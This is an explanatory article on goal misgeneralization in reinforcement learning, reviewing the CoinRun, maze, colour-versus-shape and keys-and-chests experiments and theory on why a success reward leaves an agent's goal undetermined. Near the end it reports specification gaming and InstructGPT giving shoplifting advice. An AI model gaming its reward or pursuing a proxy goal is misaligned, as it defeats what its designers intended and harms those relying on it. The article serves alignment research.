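# How a single success reward leaves an agent's goal undetermined, and whether denser rewards help

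## Rewards, policies and goals in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule assigns numbers called rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program this way to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The program received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else, and in every training level the coin lay at the far right end. The program became good at the game, but when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

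The reward matched what the researchers wanted, since the agent received it for getting coins and for nothing else. But in those training levels, a program that ran to the right end would have received exactly as much reward as one that ran to the coin.

### States, actions and returns

The *agent* is the program that acts, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each time step the environment is in some *state* (in CoinRun, the layout of the level and the positions of the character and the obstacles), and the agent picks an *action*, such as a jump or a step to the right. The environment then moves to a new state, and the *reward function*, a rule that the designer writes, assigns a number to what just happened. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. In the original CoinRun, an episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. *Quantifying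 Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced this version to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. In most of the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network that takes in an image of the game and outputs a probability for each action.

Training aims at the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it as

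$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{i-t} \, r_i$$

where $t$ is the present step, $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the step at which the episode ends, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The present reward counts in full, the next one is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on. At $\gamma = 1$ a reward counts the same whenever it comes. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts.

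Small changes in $\gamma$ greatly affect the value of distant rewards in long episodes. Cobbe and colleagues set it to 0.999 because an optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a CoinRun level. At that setting, a coin worth 10 has a discounted value of $10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.5$ from 50 steps away and about 6.1 from 500 steps away. At 0.99, which other game studies use, the coin 500 steps away would be worth less than 0.07, so an agent at the start of the level would have almost nothing to gain by heading for it.

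A typical algorithm runs the policy for many episodes, then changes the network slightly to make actions followed by a high return more probable and actions followed by a low return less probable. Over millions of steps, this moves the policy toward whatever behaviour produced higher returns in the situations it encountered.

Many algorithms, including the one that trained the coin agent, also use a *critic*, a second learned function that estimates the return still to come from a given state. The algorithm compares this estimate with what actually followed, so that an action becomes more probable when it turned out better than expected, and not merely when the return happened to be large. (In such a pair the policy goes by the name of *actor*.)

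Nothing in this training process records why a return was high. A successful CoinRun episode makes all the actions the agent took on the way to the coin more likely, including pointless jumps, whose reinforcement averages out only over many episodes.

### One walk, scored two ways

CoinRun has a *sparse terminal reward*, meaning one that comes only at the end of an episode, usually for success, and is zero at every other step. A *dense reward* comes at many or all of the steps. Scoring the same walk under both shows the difference.

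In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, Ponnock and Ho (2026) rebuilt the game's first level as a grid and listed all their rewards. In the simplest version, which has no enemies or blocks, the agent gets 100 for reaching the flagpole at the end, −50 for dying, 0.5 for each step to the right, and −0.1 for each step spent standing still. The table shows the total undiscounted reward for four invented walks under those rewards and under a success-only rule that gives 100 at the flagpole and nothing otherwise.

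| Walk | Success only | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 190 steps right, 10 pauses, reaches the flagpole | 100 | 95 − 1 + 100 = 194 |
| 120 steps right, 10 pauses, falls into a gap | 0 | 60 − 1 − 50 = 9 |
| 200 pauses, never moves | 0 | −20 |
| 20 steps right, falls into a gap | 0 | 10 − 50 = −40 |

The success-only rule treats the three failures the same. The step rewards are there to rank them, but someone had to choose the ranking. With these rewards, a character that never moves scores higher than one that sets off and falls into the first gap. The task of reaching the flagpole doesn't determine whether that ranking is right.

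The balance between the step rewards and the reward for winning is also easy to misjudge. Ponnock and Ho put the total step reward for crossing the level at about 49.5, half the reward for winning. That looks too low by a factor of about two. Their most successful agent on the plain level won essentially every game, with an average total reward of 193.9. Only 100 of that can come from the flagpole, so about 94 must have come from the step rewards.

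Discounting further increases the weight of the step rewards relative to the flagpole. With their discount factor of 0.99, the flagpole at the end of the first walk in the table is worth less than 14 when discounted to the start, while the step rewards still add up to about 41 if the pauses are spread evenly. Most of the discounted return at the start therefore comes from moving right, not from winning. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) make the same point in a footnote about their *Sonic the Hedgehog* benchmark, noting that the discount factor may leave an agent unable to use a bonus at the end of an episode.

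The term "sparse" is less clear-cut when a task gives a small fixed penalty at every step, as many do to discourage dawdling. In the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), for example, the agent receives a penalty of 0.1 for every move until it reaches the goal object, which gives a reward of 1. The agent gets feedback at every step, but the penalty is the same whichever way it moves, so it gives no information about direction.

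*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines sparse rewards in a way that covers this case. The base reward is the reward for most of the possible transitions from one state to the next, typically zero. The *reward density* is the share of transitions that give more than the base reward, and rewards are sparse when that share is above zero but far below one. There is no cut-off, so the measure can only rank tasks against each other. By this measure, the mazes have a sparse reward despite the fee. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* also warns that sparsity alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is.

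### Why designers choose one or the other

A success signal usually matches the task. If the designer wants the agent to reach the flagpole, rewarding it only for doing so leaves little room for error in specifying the reward. But this signal can be very hard to learn from, because an agent that never succeeds gets the same return from every episode, so the algorithm has no basis for ranking actions.

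*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a video-generating model to solve puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the model's success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle about joining matching dots, the success rate rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

The usual remedy is partial credit. *T1* (2026) describes training software agents on long tasks where complete solutions were too rare to learn from. A solved-or-not reward gave zero both to attempts that met most of the requirements and to attempts that met none. The developers instead based the reward on the number of automatic checks an attempt passed. This method requires enough checks, and one of the task collections they considered had too few.

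Denser rewards sometimes only speed up training. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One version received rewards for the direction and size of each turn, while another received −1 for each step and 100 at the end. The second version trained more slowly but reached the same performance.

Step rewards also don't guarantee quick learning. On Ponnock and Ho's plain level, three of their four algorithms won nearly every game, but the fourth, a neural-network method, won 10.6% with the same rewards. Ponnock and Ho attribute the low win rate to the method's memory of past play, which filled with deaths.

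The drawback of a dense reward is that it relies on a guess about what progress looks like. The *Sonic* benchmark of Nichol and colleagues gives reward in proportion to how far right of the start the character has got, for a total of 9,000 at the end of the level, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for finishing fast. Standard algorithms make progress on new levels easily with this reward. But some levels require going left for a long stretch. In one, an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to double back and return to the score they had before turning round, and for part of that time every correct move loses reward. For their baseline agents, Nichol and colleagues changed the reward so that agents gained it only for getting further right than before and lost none for going back. This helped considerably, though the new reward still did not indicate when to turn round.

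Experts often guess wrong when designing rewards, even for small problems. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty.

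About 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy did not accomplish the task. Booth and colleagues attribute this partly to the experts rating each situation by how good it looked, while the algorithm adds up the ratings over the whole episode. For example, being hungry but not thirsty looks like progress, so an expert might reward it as much as being fed. The best policy would then be to stand at the water and drink.

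### The reward function and the learned goal

The grid-world experts wrote reward functions that differed from what they wanted, so the mismatch existed before any agent had learned anything. The coin agent's reward function did match what the researchers wanted, but the agent's behaviour departed from both. Describing that case requires a definition of an agent's goal that does not simply equate it with the reward function. The reward function is part of the training set-up, while the trained coin agent is a network that turns images into actions and plays the same way when no reward is computed.

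Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, propose inferring goals from behaviour. An agent's behaviour in some setting is consistent with a goal if one can view the agent as performing that task well there, with no further training. The definition does not require the agent to represent the goal internally or to want anything. Several goals can also be consistent with the same behaviour. In the training levels of CoinRun, both "get the coin" and "get to the right end" fit the agent's behaviour, and only a level with the coin elsewhere can show which of them still does.

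Some failures in a new situation reveal an agent's goal, while others show only that it has lost its abilities. One agent that Shah and colleagues discuss had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside a bot that already knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its abilities, getting stuck near one edge of the map and doing nothing that made sense. When they left its view alone and swapped the bot for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully past the obstacles, but it used that skill to follow the bot despite repeated penalties.

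Brown and Young tested whether it is useful to describe small networks as having goals. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, with only one object in each maze. They then put each agent into mazes with two objects, covering every pairing of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. The training reward had not determined these choices, so the agents could have chosen erratically. But when the researchers used some of the pairs to fit a single score for each object, separately for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. This is evidence that each agent had a fairly stable ranking of the objects, which is enough to make "goal" a useful summary of its behaviour, whatever happens inside the network.

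The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, in training and afterwards. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that "incentivizes similar behavior" in training but not in new environments (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025). Langosco and colleagues call the reward the agent was trained on the "intended objective" and the reward it appears to optimize the "behavioral objective". The coin agent's proxy goal was something like moving right.

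The coin agent's behaviour raises two questions. Why can a single success signal, even a correct one, fit so many different goals? And if the training levels stay the same, does rewarding the agent more often along the way reduce the number of goals that fit?

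## What the coin, maze and key experiments found

Since at least 2016, researchers had argued on blogs and forums that a trained system might skilfully pursue something other than what its reward specified. According to *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), nobody had demonstrated this in an experiment by mid-2021. That forum post described four demonstrations. The following year, Langosco and colleagues published a revised set: the coin game, two mazes, and a game with keys and chests.

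All four experiments used the same method. The researchers trained an agent on game levels where two goals lead to the same or nearly the same behaviour, using a reward that matched the task. Then, with no further training, they tested it on levels where the two goals lead to different places. The games come from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Their networks received only the current frame and had no memory of earlier ones.

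The researchers chose test levels where the possible goals lead to different behavior, so the experiments can show that a correct reward may produce the wrong goal, but not how often this happens in tasks that weren't chosen to reveal it. They also altered the training levels for the mazes and the key game. They didn't need to do this for CoinRun, because the standard game's levels vary greatly in their obstacles and enemies but always put the coin at the right end, next to a wall.

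### The moved coin

At least four goals would have earned the coin agent its full reward in training: get the coin, get to the end of the level, keep moving right, and reach the tall wall beside the coin.

For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent generally ran past it but still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, so it had kept its skills.

Counting the coins an agent collects would be a misleading test of whether it is pursuing them, because a moved coin often lies on the route to the right. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that simply moved right, with upward and downward moves mixed in at random, collected it in 55.50%. Over so many levels, a gap of 3.6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but it could arise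 without the agent pursuing the coin. The agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it would survive to pass more coins. When Armstrong and colleagues looked at how the agent played, they found it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

A better baseline keeps the agent's skills and removes only the coin from its view. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would run into an *invisible coin*, which has a position in the level but does not appear in the image, so the agent can collect it only by accident. Their trained agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level. Taken at face value, this means that the coin somewhat influenced the agent's behavior, and that "ignores the coin" is slightly too strong a description.

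Shah and colleagues did not find this pull toward the coin when they repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory, and ten separate training runs. Their agents earned nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible. So if the coin attracts such agents at all, the effect is small and depends on the details of training.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for signs of the coin in the agent's internal workings. They let a standard coin agent ask an expert agent for help whenever it was unsure, as measured by its action probabilities. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. It made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

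Trinh and colleagues next trained two controllers on the moved-coin levels to decide, at each step, whether the original agent or the expert should act. One controller received the raw image and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the original agent's internal features and called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). It mostly called the expert near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since a controller could learn to rely on ledges even if the features contained some faint information about the coin. But it fits the near-identical scores that Shah and colleagues found with the coin hidden.

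### Moving right or moving to the wall

The agent didn't pursue the coin, but its behaviour in the test still fits three goals. It could have been pursuing the end of the level, the wall or the furthest point to the right, which are all in the same place. Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by testing the agent's policy and its critic (the part that estimates the return) in turn.

The researchers first tested whether the critic's estimate changes when the coin appears or disappears. We can learn little from a high estimate near the end of a training level alone, because the reward really is close at that point. They ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The researchers also measured which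 parts of the image most affected the estimate, and the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. This second result suggests that the wall matters more, but they read it cautiously because it doesn't rule out some role for the coin.

To test the policy, they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Yet in the typical episode they plot, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall. A policy that maximized the critic's estimate would have stopped there, or turned back after overshooting.

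The critic and the policy had therefore learned different proxies. In training, the wall stood next to the coin and moving right led to the wall. The critic's estimates depended on the wall, while the policy moved right. The two could differ because the critic's estimates are used only in training and do not steer the agent during play. The training levels had nothing beyond the wall, so "go right" and "the wall is valuable" never conflicted there, and no reward could have made them agree.

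The evidence about the policy is stronger than the evidence about the critic. The critic had never received an image from beyond an end wall, so its lower estimates there may be an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar picture rather than a real ranking of places. Even so, the mismatch between the two makes it risky to infer an agent's goal from its critic. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy might pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned the correct values.

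People easily lose this distinction when they retell the experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the experiment to explain goal misgeneralization, describes the agent as heading for the coin's original location. The agent did end up there when the wall was solid, but when the wall was passable, it ran through that location and kept going.

*Understanding RL Vision* by Hilton and colleagues (2020) had suggested that another CoinRun agent's critic did value the coin, but it used only levels with the coin in its usual place. jbkjr and Langosco tested the same published agent on their levels with the coin moved, and it too ran past the coin to the end. When they applied the analysis tools to these levels, they found that the critic generally no longer assigned the coin any positive value.

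Jacob Hilton replied that the test had changed more than the coin's position. His team had trained the agent on the original CoinRun, whose images differ slightly from those of the Procgen version. He nevertheless had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

### Cheese in the corner

In the first maze experiment, the agent is a mouse that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. The standard game puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues changed the training mazes so that the cheese was always in the top right corner, which made "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right corner" equally good goals. When they tested the agent with the cheese at random spots, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

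They also trained networks with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger region at the top right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later studied 15 of these networks, with regions from 1×1 to 15×15 squares. The networks trained on the two smallest regions never went after cheese outside the top right 5×5 squares. But the network trained on the 5×5 region did not consistently pursue either goal.

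Mini and colleagues ran that network in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line.

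The straight-line distance helped to predict the mouse's choice even after Mini and colleagues took the number of steps into account. This is odd because only the number of steps affects how soon the reward arrives, so an agent that planned its route to the cheese would have no use for the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese triggers pursuit when it looks close in the image.

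Unlike the coin agent, this network clearly represented the object that earned it reward. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (grids of numbers inside the network, each laid out like a map of the maze) whose values tracked the position of the cheese. When they raised a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in that layer, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the path to the top right corner.

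The two agents probably differ partly because of their training. The cheese moved within the 5×5 region, so a mouse that tracked it would reach it sooner. The coin agent didn't need to know where the coin was, because moving right always led to it.

### A yellow gem or a red line

CoinRun and the corner maze tested whether the agent had learned to go to an object or a place. The second maze experiment tested which of two features of the same object it had learned to follow. Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line at a random position and rewarded the agent for reaching it. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" both fitted training perfectly. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

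The agent had followed colour rather than shape, but whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. Nothing in the task makes a red line a better target than a yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. In the earlier forum version, the agent also followed colour, training on a yellow gem and later choosing a yellow star over a red gem.

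The 89% is weaker evidence than it seems, because in many of the test mazes the agent could not see the red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that the game shrinks each picture from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this removed the line completely about half the time, and the gem only about 20% of the time.

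Researchers rebuilt the game with small mazes and objects that always stayed visible, and trained over 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, replicating the original finding. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others stayed with the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the selection of training levels.

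Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to how a computer stores colour. An image is stored as separate red, green and blue grids, and yellow appears in both the red and green ones. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. All of these work equally well in training, so which one it learns is arbitrary, though a person would describe any of them as "go to the yellow thing". An agent that relies on the green grid can barely detect a red line, so it goes to the gem instead.

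To test this, they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. The strength of each agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for about 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line. The explanation therefore covers much of the behaviour but not all of it, and another result contradicts it. They also trained agents on a red line against a black background, where the line is visible in only one of the three grids, and expected no ambiguity. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, these agents still split roughly evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why.

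In Brown and Young's mazes, agents tended to follow the shape of their training target more than its colour. The preference for colour in the yellow gem result is therefore best read as specific to those objects and that game.

### Keys without chests

The last experiment, Keys and Chests, differs from the others because its proxy goal never matched the reward exactly. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys, and opens a chest whenever it reaches one while holding a key. Each chest uses up one key. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests.

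The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. Suppose a training maze has four keys and eight chests. The agent can open at most four chests, and it needs every key to do so. Chests are easy to come across, so an agent that seeks keys and opens chests along the way does about as well as one whose only goal is to open chests. If a test maze has eight keys and four chests, the agent needs only four keys, and collecting the rest just delays the reward.

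The agent kept collecting keys, going out of its way to pick them all up before opening the last chest, although only half were useful. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A commenter on the forum post, adamShimi, suggested another goal that would lead to the same detours: "collect all the keys and then open all the chests".

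The agent also earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training. Detours alone would mostly delay the reward, so this suggests that it also left chests unopened. One known cause is that the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. That looks like a mistake about what is in the maze at least as much as a wrong goal, and Langosco and colleagues don't report how much of the lost reward it explains. Keys and Chests is therefore a less clear-cut case than CoinRun, where the agent did everything competently except go for the coin.

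A similar preference for keys appeared in Heist, the original game that Langosco and colleagues modified. In Heist, the agent needs a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. Some levels have fewer locks, or none. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a test of one such agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks. The three keys and the gem were each in a separate arm, so the agent could have gone directly to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. In training, a blue key had always come with a blue lock, so fetching that key first had always helped the agent reach the gem.

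## When training leaves an agent's goal undetermined

In each of these experiments, an agent earned high reward in training while behaving as if it had a goal other than the intended one. This can happen only if the other goal fits the training levels about as well as the intended one. We can define "fits" precisely by treating a goal as a reward function, whether or not anyone has trained an agent with it.

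Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde R$ a rival goal. Let $V^R(\pi)$ be the return that a policy $\pi$ earns under $R$, averaged over the training levels. The rival fits if every policy that is best for the rival is also best, or nearly best, for the intended goal:

$$V^{R}(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi') - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ that maximizes } V^{\tilde R}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall that training leaves uncorrected. It is rarely zero, because training normally stops before the policy is perfect. *Underdetermination* means that two or more goals that differ outside training fit the training rewards equally well to within $\varepsilon$.

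Even a small $\varepsilon$ allows rival goals. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the coin is away from the end in one training level out of a hundred. A policy that always runs to the end then loses at most 0.01 on average, so if $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the goal "get to the end" is still consistent with training.

### Agreement on every episode, or only on the best

Two goals can fit the same training levels in different ways. The table shows undiscounted scores for four invented CoinRun episodes under three goals. "Move right" gives a reward of 1 for each tenth of the level the agent crosses, and touching the coin ends the episode.

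| Episode | Get the coin | Reach the end | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end; agent gets there | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin at the end; agent dies halfway | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Coin on a ledge halfway; agent runs past it to the end | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin on a ledge halfway; agent takes it | 10 | 0 | 5 |

When the coin is at the end of the level, "get the coin" and "reach the end" give the same total reward in every possible episode. An agent could play such levels forever without receiving a reward that favours one goal over the other.

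"Move right" matches the other two goals only on the best episodes, when the agent reaches the end. An agent that dies halfway has still moved right but earns zero, so the training rewards contain evidence against "move right". This evidence may have no effect on the final policy, because a policy that always reaches the end earns full reward whichever goal we use to describe it. One agent that Shah and colleagues trained kept collecting shields when they were no longer useful, although no shield had ever earned it a reward.

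### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Much of the theory about which reward functions fit the same behaviour comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of inferring an agent's reward function from its actions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why this inference can fail.

One reason is that different reward functions can represent the same goal. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, since subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 changes only the zero point and the units. When rewards depend only on the state, two reward functions are equivalent exactly when you can turn one into the other by adding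 a constant and multiplying by a positive number. This ambiguity, which Amin and Singh call *representational unidentifiability*, is harmless.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in their setting, because the agent goes on collecting rewards forever, but it can in a game that ends. If CoinRun gave an extra reward of 1 for every step, then at a discount factor of 0.999, waiting out the full 1,000 steps would be worth about 632 and fetching a coin 50 steps away about 58, so the best policy would be to avoid the coin.

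Potential-based shaping adds a reward equal to the change in a score assigned to states. This difference is also harmless, because it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

The other reason, *experimental unidentifiability*, is that two reward functions may share an optimal policy in the observed environment but not in others. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Watching the agent longer in the same maze will not distinguish these possibilities, but moving the walls can, if the agent then goes to a nearby y instead of a distant x.

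Langosco and colleagues connect this harmful ambiguity to their experiments, explaining that goal misgeneralization can arise when situations that distinguish the agent's apparent goal from the intended one appear only after training.

Amin and Singh address this by changing the environment. In their simulations, an agent lived on a 10×10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried many combinations of a single maze and a setting for the inference method, and even the best combination misestimated some square's reward by more than 5. If the observer can build any environment, the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent direct choices. For every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the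 best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions would remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds.

Many reward functions can produce the same optimal behaviour. Even if an observer knows every optimal action in every state of one environment, they can assign any long-run value to each state and find a reward function that produces those values and the same optimal actions.

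Exact returns leave much less ambiguity about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the observer learns the total reward of every episode that could occur from the starting states, only two things remain undetermined. One is potential-based shaping that adds nothing to any episode's total. The other is the reward for transitions that no episode can reach, which could be anything.

If rewards were dense enough for the observer to know the reward for each separate step, the shaping would no longer be ambiguous, but that ambiguity was harmless anyway. The observer would know no more about the rewards in unreachable situations, such as reaching the end of a CoinRun training level without the coin.

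Ambiguity about the reward matters only if it affects what someone wants to use the inferred reward for. Most kinds of data are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, but not when the environment's dynamics change. Suppose a jump lands on ledge A or ledge B with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 for either landing, and another gives 10 for A and −10 for B. The jump's average reward is zero under both, so they lead to the same behaviour. In a new level where the jump always lands on A, its reward is 0 under the first function and 10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the effects of an action change, the reward an observer infers from behaviour could take any value. The proof requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads, as they do in the jump example.

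Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents whose choices are partly random. Such an agent gets a bonus for keeping its options open, so it takes better actions more often but gives every action some chance. Its behaviour reveals more than that of a strict optimizer, because the probabilities show how much better one action is than another. It still does not reveal the reward. For any function $v$ that assigns values to states, the reward

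$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed policy $\pi$. Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus for randomness, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

With 100 states and four actions in each, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one value for each state.

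A second environment can remove this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. The actions' effects must differ enough between the two environments. Cao and colleagues state this condition as a set of linear equations.

### From watching an agent to training one

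These theorems are about an observer who sees behaviour and infers a reward. In training, the designer supplies the reward and the algorithm produces the behaviour, so the results don't automatically apply to training.

An observer may be unable to rule out a reward function even though it does not fit training in the sense defined above. A reward that is the same everywhere is one example. Every policy is optimal under it, so an observer can never rule it out, however many environments the agent visits. But it does not fit training, because most of these policies would never reach the coin.

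The encouraging results apply least well to training. Amin and Singh, like Cao and colleagues, assume that the agent already has one fixed reward function and acts on it in every environment, which isn't guaranteed for a network in training. A few well-chosen environments may be enough to reveal an agent's goal, but it doesn't follow that training in them would be enough to instil the intended one.

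The negative results carry over better. If the same policy is best for two goals throughout the training levels, then full reward in those levels is no evidence for one goal over the other, and playing more episodes of the same levels will not change that. The training rewards also do not directly constrain behaviour in situations that training never reaches. Behaviour there depends on how the network generalizes, which the theorems do not cover.

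### Distinguishing levels

The remedy in the observer's case was to add environments where the candidate goals lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* draws a similar distinction between training levels. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is *distinguishing* by a margin $C$ if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns an intended return more than $C$ below the best possible.

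A mouse starts in the middle of a straight corridor, ten steps from either end. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The proxy goal is to reach the right end as soon as possible, and the episode ends when the mouse gets to that end. If the cheese is at the right end, every policy that is optimal for the proxy also reaches the cheese as early as possible, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is at the left end, a mouse that pursues the proxy gets no reward under the intended goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy for the intended goal gets about 0.9, so the level is distinguishing by any margin below that.

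The words "at least one" mean that training in a distinguishing level may not correct the wrong goal. Suppose a maze has two equally short routes to the corner, with the cheese on only one of them. The level is distinguishing because a mouse heading for the corner might take the route without the cheese. But a mouse that heads for the corner and happens to prefer the route with the cheese earns full reward, so training in that level does not correct it. This is why the paper's full term is "possibly proxy distinguishing".

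Whether a level is distinguishing also depends on the proxy. A CoinRun level with the coin on a ledge separates the intended goal from both "reach the end" and "reach the wall". It does not separate those two proxies from each other, so Langosco and colleagues needed the passable wall. A designer who adds levels to rule out one proxy may fail to rule out another.

The risk is greatest when distinguishing levels are rare in training and common afterwards. In the coin experiment, no training level distinguished "reach the end" from the intended goal. The definition assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. If the designer got it wrong, training on those levels may reinforce the wrong behaviour.

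### Other ways to go wrong

A mistake in the reward function leads to *specification gaming*, in which an agent does something unwanted that still earns a high reward. The grid-world agent that stands at the water and drinks is an example. Goal misgeneralization can look the same from outside, but Langosco and colleagues point out that the two are easy to tell apart, because an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly in the new situation on the same reward that trained it. The coin agent, for example, gets no reward for running past the coin.

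This check works only if someone knows what the reward would have been. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting even though OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The training might have contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people who rated answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first, and they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback itself was at fault. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is correct.

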